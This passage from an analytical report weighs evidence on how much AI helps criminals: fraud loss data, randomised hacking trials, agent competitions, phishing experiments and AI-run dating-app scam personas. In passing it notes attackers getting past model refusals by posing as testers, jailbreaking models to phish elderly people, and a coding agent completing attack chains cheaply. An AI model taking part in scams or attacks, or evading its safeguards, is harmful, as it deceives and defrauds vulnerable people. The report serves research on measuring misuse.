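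The breakdown by type of crime suggests that the label mainly picks up AI that victims can see or hear. In investment fraud, where criminals use fake videos of celebrities, complaints mentioning AI made up 7.3% of losses. In business email compromise, where a fraudster poses as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money, the share was 1%. A chatbot can write such an email, but the recipient has no reason to suspect that one did.

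Complaints that mentioned AI also involved larger losses, averaging about $39,900 compared with $20,700 for all complaints. This difference doesn't show that AI nearly doubles what a fraudster can take, because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, made up 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud, the average loss was about $145,000 in complaints that mentioned AI and $118,500 overall, which reduces the ratio from 1.9 to 1.2. The remaining gap could easily come from differences between victims. People aged 60 and over, who often have more savings to lose, filed 14% of the AI complaints and reported 39% of the losses.

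The FBI did not track AI complaints in 2024, so there is no trend yet. When the next count appears, a rise could mean that criminals are using AI in more fraud, or just that more victims have heard of deepfakes.

### Scammers who pay AI vendors

A Chainalysis comparison looks much closer to a measurement of uplift. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scams with links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 taken by scams without such links.

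According to Investment Executive, Chainalysis used blockchain data to identify known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, and labelled them as AI users. A recorded payment is firmer evidence than a victim's impression that AI was involved. But scammers who used a free chatbot, paid by card or ran an open-weight model would be counted in the group without AI, which would tend to make any true effect look smaller.

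A bigger problem is that the scammers chose whether to buy AI tools, and large operations have more money for tools and more staff to use them. Suppose there are 1,000 scam operations, of which 100 are large and take $5 million each, and 900 are small and take $500,000 each. Suppose also that AI makes no difference to what any of them take. If 60 of the large operations and 45 of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average $3.07 million and the rest $0.70 million. The buyers would take 4.4 times as much without any uplift from AI, which is almost exactly the ratio Chainalysis found.

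Chainalysis's other figures fit this explanation fairly well. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that the AI-linked operations took an average of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for the others, and received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. That works out to about $138 per transfer with AI and $133 without, though these are averages across operations, so neither is a typical victim's loss. The AI-linked operations were therefore collecting about nine times as many payments of about the same size. AI could produce that difference by letting each scammer talk to more people at once, which is also how romance scammers on the forums used it, but so could having nine times as many employees.

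The blockchain records the date of every payment, so Chainalysis could run a better test on the same scammers by comparing each operation's daily income before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, alongside similar operations that hadn't bought anything yet. Growing businesses tend to buy more tools, so some bias would remain, but a sudden jump in income after the purchase would be much better evidence than the 4.5 figure.

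*AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that TRM Labs' index of AI use in cryptocurrency crime rose from about 28 out of 100 in 2024 to 54 in 2026. The index measures adoption, which can increase without criminals stealing more. A score of 54 also doesn't mean that criminals used AI in 54% of crimes.

### Three headline percentages

In May 2026 the security news site Hackread ran the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". In the article itself, Hackread's *Verizon DBIR*, 31% is the share of all breaches in Verizon's yearly study, whether or not they involved AI, that began with an exploited software flaw. The article also says AI speeds up the search for flaws, and the headline seems to have combined the two points.

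ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), a notice from the Thai government's computer emergency team, then repeated the mistake, putting the 31% in its headline and citing Hackread as its source. Mintz's *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, a law firm's summary, got the number right. It listed AI as one reason for the rise in exploited flaws, along with companies' slow updates and a growing number of internet-connected systems. Verizon's evidence on AI came mostly from accounts Anthropic had banned, not from the breaches.

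The security company CrowdStrike reported that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025, a year in which, according to Ky Free Press, it tracked 281 groups. The 89% figure is harder to check because CrowdStrike decides which groups count as AI-enabled, and a percentage rise doesn't show how many attacks there were to begin with.

Labelling the attacker instead of the attack as AI-enabled can also produce an increase when the number of attacks hasn't changed. Suppose CrowdStrike knew of 9 groups that used AI in 2024 and 17 in 2025, and every group carried out the same number of attacks in both years. Attacks by AI-enabled adversaries would rise by 89% (17 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.89), while the total number of attacks stayed the same. The number of groups using AI probably did grow a lot by 2025, given how many office workers had started using it.

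CrowdStrike also reported a change in results. The average time intruders took to move from the first computer to another part of the network fell from 48 minutes to 29. This figure is more useful, but it covers all the intrusions CrowdStrike measured and has no comparison group without AI. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's work on tracking attackers, was also more cautious than one would expect from the 89% figure. He described a criminal who used AI to build ransomware without understanding cryptography. CrowdStrike's researchers found the flaws and broke it, and the criminal didn't get paid. If that person would otherwise have rented working ransomware, the uplift was negative.

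The boldest of the three claims, that about 80% of ransomware attacks were AI-driven, came from a 2025 working paper by researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. They based the figure on some 2,800 incidents, but they classified the gangs rather than the individual incidents, and counted an attack as AI-driven if they attributed it to a gang they believed used AI. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, objected that the paper classed almost every major ransomware gang as using AI without evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper down that autumn after the criticism.

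The method would have been unreliable even with good evidence about the gangs. A ransomware brand's affiliates break into networks separately, so one affiliate's use of a chatbot is weak evidence about the others' attacks. Using AI to write a ransom note is also very different from having it run the attack. Nobody has measured the true share, so the withdrawal doesn't show that it is low.

### Before and after ChatGPT

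Another approach is to ignore the labels and check whether crime grew faster after chatbots became widely available. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of that year's losses came before it. The FBI's totals go back far enough to compare growth before and after its release.

| Year | Losses reported to the FBI | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
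| 2021 | $6.9 billion | +64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | +49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | +21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | +33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | +26% |

In percentage terms, losses grew faster before ChatGPT than after it, but the two largest dollar increases came in 2024 and 2025. Which of these matters depends on what losses would have been without AI, and that can't be determined from the table. If losses had kept growing by the average dollar amount of 2021 and 2022, they would have reached about $19.5 billion in 2025, $1.4 billion less than the actual total. Growth at the percentage rate of those two years would have brought them to about $39.5 billion, almost $19 billion more than the actual total. The first assumption would suggest that AI slightly increased losses and the second that it greatly reduced them, and neither gives a believable estimate of uplift.

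Other things also changed in these years. The pandemic pushed shopping, work and friendship online in 2020 and 2021, which gave fraudsters more people to reach. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia built large scam centres, staffed partly by victims of human trafficking. Cryptocurrency investment fraud alone cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes much of it to these groups. Complaints rose only 27% from 2020 to 2025, while the average loss per complaint roughly quadrupled. AI may have contributed to that increase in the average loss, but a shift from quick tricks to long confidence scams would also have raised it.

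Cryptocurrency thefts show no jump either. Chainalysis counted $3.3 billion stolen in 2021 and $3.8 billion in 2022, according to OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023), and about $3.4 billion in each of 2024 and 2025. AI could still have had an effect, because better security may have offset some of the attackers' gains. Decentralised finance services accounted for over 82% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2022, but their losses later stayed low even as the money held in them recovered, which Chainalysis took as a sign of better security. The dollar value of a theft also depends on the price of the coins that day.

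Recent totals tend to be incomplete because investigators keep finding criminal addresses. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), Chainalysis raised its estimate of all cryptocurrency crime in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion. Theft totals should change less, because thefts are easier to spot on the blockchain than most other crimes, but a small fall in the latest year may still disappear as more addresses are found.

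The release of ChatGPT may be the wrong date for a before-and-after comparison. The 2022 version could not run a break-in, and forum members did not widely adopt Claude for coding until January 2026. Comparing losses before and after that month would be a better test of AI agents, though it would have to account for Binance.

A comparison group would help more than a better date. Researchers could compare frauds that depend on long conversations, such as romance scams, with crimes that involve little talking, such as the use of stolen cards. If the first kind grew much faster once good chatbots were available, AI would be a plausible cause. But some of that difference could come from criminals switching between the two. If a card thief took up romance scams because a chatbot made them easier, card losses would fall and scam losses would rise, and the gap between them would exaggerate how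 much harm AI had added overall.

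## Trials of people hacking with and without AI

Randomised controlled trials provide the comparison group that loss totals lack. They assign people at random to work with or without AI, so any difference between the groups' results should come from the AI or chance. Few such trials cover hacking. The one that comes closest to testing a whole attack is RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute, introduced in the first section.

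### RAND's trial of 157 people

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. They sorted 157 people into skill tiers, all below the level of expert hackers, and gave half of them AI. Those with AI used the leading models of the time as chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All participants had eight hours for three attack chains, which are practice attacks that run from the first step to the last.

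With AI, completion of the easiest chain rose by an estimated 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but the main estimates were generally not statistically significant. Technical participants who finished a challenge were 1.4 times as fast with AI, compared with 2.2 times for novices. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift and thinks that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. It would be useful to know the proportions, because a thief with money at stake probably needs less encouragement than a volunteer. Volunteers always know whether they have a chatbot, as Paskov and colleagues point out, so their expectations can affect the result. Novices who learn that others got AI may give up early, which would widen the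 gap between the groups even if the AI taught nobody anything.

### What "not significant" means in a small trial

Suppose 15 of 40 novices with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 8 of 40 without it. These numbers are invented, but the gap of 17.5 percentage points is close to RAND's. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from about −2 to +37 points. It includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant, but it also includes 35 points, which would be a very large effect. A trial like this hardly narrows down the answer, so reporting it as "AI made no difference" would be a mistake.

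Statistical power is the chance that a trial detects an effect that exists. If AI truly raised the completion rate from 20% to 38%, a trial with 40 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 44% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% power would take about 96 people per group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,100 per group, so RAND had little chance of confirming an effect the size of the 5 percentage points it estimated for technical participants. An effect that size would still matter a lot among criminals who make thousands of attempts.

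The apparent 13-point difference between novices and technical participants is even less certain. With 40 people in each of four groups, its margin of error would be nearly 30 points.

If none of the roughly 78 people with AI had finished a harder chain, a true completion rate above about 4% would be unlikely. RAND reports that nearly all failed, so we can be fairly confident that the chatbots of 2025 did not turn most people like these into capable attackers. But completion is a crude measure when almost everyone fails, because someone whom AI helped reach the second-last step counts the same as someone who never started.

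Kelly and colleagues recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals and using a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims (0.005 instead of the usual 0.05). The stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also cut the statistical power in the example from 44% to about 16%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) instead treats uplift studies as descriptive, with no single correct sample size, though larger is better. Most uplift studies are small. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants.

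Even a larger sample would consist of volunteers rather than criminals. One of those interviewees, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried about whether the laboratory resembled the real world closely enough, and said that if it didn't, "who cares about the uplift". Real attackers can also spend weeks on an attack. Extra time could shrink the uplift if people without AI eventually catch up, or increase it if people with AI learn to use it better.

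### A clearer result on one task

A smaller trial, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), did find a significant effect. It studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from only its finished, machine-readable form. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malware.

The researchers recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 experts. Each person analysed two programs of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without. The order, and which program was paired with AI, were random. The available models were from around 2024, with GPT-4o as the default. Participants wrote down how each program worked, and two researchers scored each answer from 0 to 8. The "understanding rate" was the score divided by the minutes spent.

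With AI, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded rates. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.03), which meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance but not the stricter 1% threshold. The experts' rate barely changed, and the AI's invented findings sometimes misled them, particularly when they were looking for security flaws.

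Basque and colleagues conclude that AI brought novices up to the experts' level, because they found no significant difference between the two. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two were equal, for the same reason that RAND's result is weak evidence of no uplift. The evidence for the doubling is stronger.

The result also applies only to reverse engineering, which is one part of an attack. If reverse engineering takes up a fifth of an attacker's time, doubling its speed shortens the whole job by a tenth. The participants also couldn't run the programs they were studying, which a real analyst would normally do.

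In both trials, the estimated gains were larger for novices than for more skilled people. This gives some support to the idea that AI narrows the skill gap, though neither trial tested whether a novice could then steal from anyone.

### How refusals change the result

In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer them. Of those, 40% (about 16 people, or one in five of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-ups, which slowed them down.

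The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is the right measure for a company that wants to know what its product adds as sold. It may understate how much an open-weight model with its safeguards removed would help a criminal, although such a model may also be less capable. As earlier sections described, attackers also sometimes get past a commercial model's safeguards, for instance by posing as professional testers.

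The amount of uplift the refusals prevented is unknown. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not reveal it, because people who got further into an attack probably made more alarming requests and so were refused more often. A trial could measure it by randomly assigning a third group to use the same model without its safeguards in a closed laboratory.

Refusal rates can also change during a study. The cybersecurity researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had noticed that "the same exact model" refused much more often when the experiment started than when it was being planned. The provider had updated the model, and the team could no longer get the old version. If a similar update happened during RAND's roughly four-month trial, the 18 points would be an average over a more helpful and a less helpful version of the chatbot.

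In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave 41 people an AI assistant during a 24-hour university hacking contest. Several contestants also complained about safety restrictions, calling them the assistant's most frustrating feature. AI agents working alone on the same challenges did not run into the same problems. The researchers suspect that some contestants misunderstood what had gone wrong, so some of the problems they blamed on the model may have come from how they asked for help.

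### The same challenges with an agent

Four weeks after RAND published its trial on 28 May 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had solved all the same challenges using models available in April. Each challenge took under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20. The prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stuck processes.

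This is consistent with the trial. The participants had used chatbots from August 2025 and had to carry out the attacks themselves, so advice helped them only if they could apply it. In the follow-up, newer models ran the commands, read the results and tried again, and people did very little. RAND changed both the models and how they were used, so it's unclear from the results how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents and the 2026 models as chatbots would help separate the two effects.

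The university contest suggests that both matter. Tang and colleagues found that poor prompts and missing context often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. Some beginners kept repeating their requests in the hope of a better answer. The researchers also ran 12 combinations of agent software and Claude models on the contest's 17 new challenges. The best combination would have come second overall, with 4,900 of 7,700 points, for about $96 in model costs. With weaker models, though, all the agent designs did about equally badly.

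RAND's follow-up is a test of what the AI can do under the test conditions. It is not a trial, because nobody randomly assigned people to work with or without the agent. The researchers supervising the agent had already run a study on these challenges. A novice might not notice that a process had stuck, or might misread a partial success. Sperisen and colleagues think anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same, which is plausible given how simple their prompts were, but they didn't have novices try it.

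Ten people could be enough for such a trial. If five novices with the agent all completed a hard chain and five without AI all failed, the p-value would be about 0.008, which is significant by the usual standard. The earlier trial needed far more people because it was designed to detect a much smaller effect.

The low cost and short times need qualifying because the runs were not all independent. In at least one case, an AI model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left behind on the target. A fresh start might have cost more, though even several times $20 would still be very cheap. RAND treats this as a finding about attacks, since a partly repaired system could give the next intruder a head start.

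The targets also had no defenders watching for intruders or trying to shut them out, and Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders too. The follow-up is strong evidence that the technical difficulty of these challenges no longer protects anyone, but much weaker evidence about how often a novice would succeed against a company with a competent security team.

### Why the trials date so quickly

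By the time RAND published its trial, the models in it were about nine months old. The research organisation METR estimates that AI's software engineering ability has doubled roughly every 4.2 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the ability of the models available to attackers would have doubled about twice between the selection of the trial's models and its publication.

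Repeating a trial with a new model takes longer than rerunning a benchmark, which can be done overnight, because a trial needs new participants. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that those participants will also have had more practice with AI than the last group. On a cautious reading, RAND's trial describes what people like its participants could do with a chatbot in late 2025. It can't show that AI gives hackers little help in December 2026.

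Results from people who worked without AI stay useful for longer because they don't depend on a model that has since been replaced. Researchers can compare new agents' results with these without recruiting anybody. RAND did this informally. *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026) does it more systematically, by running agents alone on the programs that Basque and colleagues gave their participants and comparing the agents' results with the participants'. This is quicker than a new trial, but it compares the agent with a person, and uplift depends on what a person can do with the agent.

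### NeuroGrid: more teams, but no random assignment

In November 2025, many more people directed AI agents in a competition called NeuroGrid. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran it over three days with 36 challenges. According to Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-agent teams attempted at least one challenge. Of these, 441 human-only teams (46%) and 87 AI-agent teams (73%) solved at least one.

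The 27-point gap has a margin of error of only about 9 points, so chance can't explain it. But the teams chose which group to join, so the gap also reflects any other differences between people who set up a hacking agent for a competition and people who don't. If the AI teams contained more experienced hackers, they would have done better anyway. Everyone faced the same challenges, but the groups were not controlled, although Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison". RAND's trial had fair groups, but they were too small.

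Enthusiasm could matter as much as skill. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved none, and some of them may have given up after looking at one problem. But registered AI teams were only slightly more likely than registered human-only teams to attempt a challenge (about 77% compared with 72%).

Press accounts differed on who benefited from AI, but Hack The Box's own figures show that they used different measures. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised the strongest teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams.

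| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams had their largest advantage in solving challenges when the comparison included weaker teams, and their largest advantage in speed among the strongest teams. (The solve rates cover all teams in each row, while the speeds cover only teams that solved the challenge.) SecurityBrief US reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than similar human-only teams, but a slower team can still solve more challenges, so "hinders rookies" is misleading. Help Net Security described AI teams as slightly slower on average, whereas Hack The Box's briefing puts them 43% ahead.

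Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human-only teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solved, so the 3.2 doesn't mean that AI teams solved 3.2 times as many challenges. Suppose AI teams solved one challenge 60% of the time and another 6% of the time, while human-only teams managed 50% and 1%. The ratios are 1.2 and 6, which average 3.6, although the AI teams solved only about 1.3 times as many challenges overall. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box gives solve rates of 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

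The rows of the table also don't show whether novices or experts gained more from AI. Hack The Box sorted teams by their performance in the contest, which AI may have affected. A team of beginners with an excellent agent could finish near the top and count as elite. RAND and Basque et al. instead classified people by skill or experience, so their results are better evidence on this question despite their small samples.

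The best human-only team still outperformed the best AI team in November 2025, solving all 36 challenges to the AI team's 32. The distinction between human and AI teams has since become less clear. In Hack The Box's 2026 competition for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had registered an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75, according to figures in the company's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. The company warns that this doesn't prove agents caused the better results. Agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the correct answers across the whole contest, but that doesn't measure AI's contribution, because people could have solved challenges with a chatbot's help and submitted the answers from ordinary accounts.

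## Phishing, voice cloning and scams

Researchers can test how well phishing and scams work on victims by sending people deceptive messages written by AI and by humans, then counting how many fall for each. This is closer to measuring real harm than the practice attacks in the last section, which measured what attackers can do. But nearly all of these experiments stop when somebody clicks on a link, and a click alone may not harm the victim.

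### The 2024 experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to the recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic phishing email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for emails that AI personalised and wrote on its own, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct before they were sent.

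The researchers concluded that AI performed on par with the experts, but with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on that comparison is roughly 28 percentage points either way. A formatting error may also have helped the experts. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that 11 of the 24 expert emails had the error. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked (73%), compared with five of the other 13 (38%), though this difference could also be due to chance.

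The AI-written emails drew more clicks than the generic email by a margin too large to attribute to chance, but emails that experts wrote without AI did just as well. The uplift in click rate was 42 percentage points for a criminal who would otherwise have sent the generic email, and about zero for one who could already write like the experts.

A later study of older people did not compare AI-written emails with human-written ones. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on at least one. This shows that AI-written phishing can deceive older people, but not whether it deceives more of them than human-written emails would. Sending human-written emails to half of the volunteers would have provided a baseline. The 11% also doesn't show that older people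 are harder to fool than students, because the emails were different and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email.

### A much larger test

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university and found that a human expert was clearly better than AI at phishing them.

| | Heiding and colleagues, 101 people | Czybik and colleagues, 7,741 people |
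|---|---|---|
| Generic email | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Human expert, personalised | 54% | 24.2% |
| AI alone, personalised | 54% | 10.0% |
| AI with human editing | 56% | not tested |

Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, while Czybik and colleagues' 2026 experiment used small open-weight models on their own computers. The human expert in the 2026 experiment wrote a separate email for each of 100 people, whereas the experts in the 2024 experiment wrote one email for their whole group. The 2026 result is therefore a fairly good measure of how cheap AI compares with careful human work, but it probably understates what a leading model can do.

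Czybik and colleagues report that AI-personalised phishing emails had 2.74 times the click rate of generic ones. That figure seems too high, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom a web search had found nothing, and these people clicked less often than their colleagues. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees who had public information online, and about 6% of them clicked. The 10% click rate for the AI-personalised emails is about 1.7 times that.

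How much a higher click rate matters depends on what the attacker wants. A fraudster who steals from each victim separately could gain almost in proportion to the number of clicks, while someone trying to break into a company may need only one. If 30 employees each have a 6% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 84% (1 − 0.94³⁰). At 10% each, it is about 96%, so raising the click rate by two thirds raises the chance of at least one click by only about a seventh.

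The human advantage was larger still in an earlier experiment with 112 people, reported in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024). According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates reached 44% for AI-written messages and 79% for human-written ones. The later experiment's rate of 54% for both was 10 percentage points higher for AI-written messages and 25 points lower for human-written ones. The two experiments used different people and messages, so they are a poor basis for a trend.

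### Cost per person deceived

AI can give a large uplift by making each attempt cheaper, even if its click rate is no higher than an expert's. The cost per person deceived is the cost of one message divided by the share of recipients it deceives.

In this invented example, a criminal pays a worker $6 an hour. A personal message takes the worker half an hour to write, so it costs $3. An AI-written one costs 5 cents, and both deceive 10% of recipients. The criminal could also send everybody the same message for 1 cent each, which deceives 1%. The last column adds $6 per deceived person for the hour the worker spends turning them into a paying victim.

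| Method | Cost per message | Share deceived | Cost per person deceived | Including follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes each message | $3.00 | 10% | $30.00 | $36.00 |
| AI writes each message | $0.05 | 10% | $0.50 | $6.50 |
| Everybody gets the same message | $0.01 | 1% | $1.00 | $7.00 |

With $300 to spend on messages, the criminal deceives 10 people by hand and 600 with AI, although the share of recipients deceived is the same. A mass spammer who switches to AI only halves the cost of messages, and saves just 7% once the cost of follow-up is included. AI-written messages help most when the alternative is expensive personal work, or when there are too few possible victims to make up for a low success rate with volume. They are of limited use if people must still handle all the conversation that follows.

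The figures from Czybik and colleagues allow a similar calculation of the cost per click. Their expert spent seven minutes on each email, while the AI's emails cost about 3 cents each, or 30 cents per click. At the global average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $2.25 an hour, the expert's time would cost $1.08 per click, 3.6 times as much as AI. At the US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, it would cost about $16.70, or 55 times as much. AI was cheaper in both cases even though recipients clicked on its emails less than half as often. Neither comparison includes the cost of building the AI system.

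Heiding and colleagues make the bolder claim that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. They count 30 minutes of work for each recipient of an expert email, but their experts sent one email to the whole group. Divided among the 24 recipients, 30 minutes is 75 seconds each. In their middle scenario at the global wage, using 75 seconds instead would raise the experts' profit from $1.20 an hour to about $80, not far below the AI's $98. The researchers argue that one email wouldn't work on a larger and more varied audience. That is probably true, but many real audiences, such as the staff of one firm, have a lot in common.

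### From a click to a loss

Profit also depends on how many clicks lead to a payment, which nobody has measured well. Heiding and colleagues used conversion rates from online marketing, ranging from 0.6% to 7.9%, and assumed an average payment of $136. They estimated that building an AI phishing system would cost about $16,000, which a criminal would recover by targeting about 2,800 people at the highest rate or about 46,000 at the lowest.

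*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an experiment at a large organisation, also recorded whether people entered data after clicking. One set of 684 AI-written emails led to 87 clicks, and 35 recipients, or 40% of those who clicked, entered data. That rate is far above the marketing rates, but a stolen password is not yet a financial loss. One participant in the study of older people, a retired physician aged 85, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

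Ethics rules prevent experiments from carrying a scam through to theft, so researchers can't test whether a volunteer's bank would have stopped it. Even testing whether people click involves a compromise over consent. Heiding and colleagues got an ethics board's approval to hide the purpose of their emails and explained it afterwards. Czybik and colleagues ran their test as part of mandatory security training, so employees did not consent individually, but the university insisted on warning them beforehand.

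A warning probably lowers click rates for every email, but perhaps not equally. The human-written generic email resembled ones from the university's earlier training, so employees may have been especially good at spotting it. If so, the experiment would exaggerate the advantage of personalisation.

Both experiments understate what personalisation adds in practice if real spam filters stop more generic emails than personalised ones. Heiding and colleagues dropped generic emails that filters had blocked in pilot tests, and no filter blocked an AI-written one. Czybik and colleagues had the university's filter let everything through.

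### Fake dating apps

Many scams need weeks of conversation, which is where AI could save the most labour. The scams section of Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the service as fully human but used Claude to play most of the people on it. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Users who used up their allowance had to pay to keep chatting.

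That is almost 170,000 messages a day. If a worker can send 60 an hour for eight hours, the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match that. The AI therefore replaced a large workforce, but the whole scam didn't necessarily depend on it. Without AI, the studio might have hired those workers, run a smaller operation or given up, and the uplift would be different in each case.

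The studio still employed real people, with about one real profile for every three AI personas. These employees made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were authentic. Another AI model suggested replies for them to send. AI did most of the talking, but people still handled the parts where a user might insist on seeing a live human. A scammer who relies on text faces a similar problem in the fake job interviews used in cryptocurrency thefts.

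Anthropic doesn't report how much users spent, but the studio's records could provide an unusually good test of uplift if investigators ever get them. The apps mixed AI personas and real people in the same feed, and users couldn't tell which was which. Investigators could compare how much money similar users spent talking to AI personas and to real workers. This test would be imperfect because the workers also had help from AI, but it would avoid the main weakness of the Chainalysis comparison, in which larger scam operations may simply have bought more AI.

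The harm in this case isn't only financial. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users revealed serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception.

### Voice clones on Wall Street

In August 2026, IBTimes UK's *Wall Street's Biggest Hedge Funds Didn't Get Hacked* reported that attackers had phoned employees of major investment firms to try to gain access to internal systems, allegedly using AI-generated voices to pose as executives and colleagues. According to the headline, the voice clones "came alarmingly close", but the fact that an attack failed doesn't show how close it came to succeeding.

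A scam call that succeeds with a cloned voice might have succeeded without it. A caller can claim to be an executive in any voice, and many employees of a large firm have never spoken to its chief executive. A firm that already tests its staff with fake phishing emails could measure the difference by making fake scam calls, randomly assigning employees to hear either a colleague's cloned voice or an unfamiliar one. The colleagues whose voices it cloned would have to agree, and the test would be most informative with employees who know those voices well.

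These reports also can't show how often voice cloning works, because firms have strong reasons not to disclose a call that succeeded, and some employees may never learn that they spoke to an impostor.

### How much malicious email AI writes

Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that, by April 2025, AI was writing at least 51% of spam but only about 14% of business email compromise messages. They analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected.

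No one can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a particular email, so the team relied on detectors, which wrongly flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. To estimate how often the detectors wrongly flagged human writing, the researchers ran them on emails from before ChatGPT, when almost every flag must have been a false alarm. They checked how often the detectors missed AI writing by using emails they had generated with AI.

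To correct for both errors, the true share is calculated as the share flagged minus the false alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. If a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails, has a 1% false alarm rate and flags 14% of a batch, the true share is about 16% (13 ÷ 79). If the false alarm rate is really 8%, the share falls to about 8% (6 ÷ 72). For a batch with 51% flagged, the same change lowers the estimate only from 63% to 60%. The finding that AI writes a lot of spam is therefore much less sensitive to the false alarm rate than the figure for business email compromise.

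False alarm rates could have risen since 2022 if people's own writing has become more like a chatbot's, and that rise can't be measured from old emails. The sample also leaves out emails that got past Barracuda's filters. If AI-written emails are more likely to get past the filters, the study underestimates the share of emails written by AI.

Lead author Hao told Columbia Engineering that the team found attackers mainly used AI to improve their writing, not to change their methods. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that attackers also seemed to be testing different wordings to see which worked best. Either use could make an email more effective, but the 51% only measures the share of spam that AI wrote. Spammers sent huge amounts of email before they had chatbots, and many of those AI-written emails would have been sent anyway, with more spelling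 mistakes.

The 14% estimate for business email compromise is also far above the FBI's figure of 1%, which is the share of losses from this crime reported in complaints that mentioned AI. The first is a share of emails and the second a share of losses, so they needn't match, but the gap supports the FBI's belief that many victims don't realise AI was involved.

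## Tests of AI agents working alone

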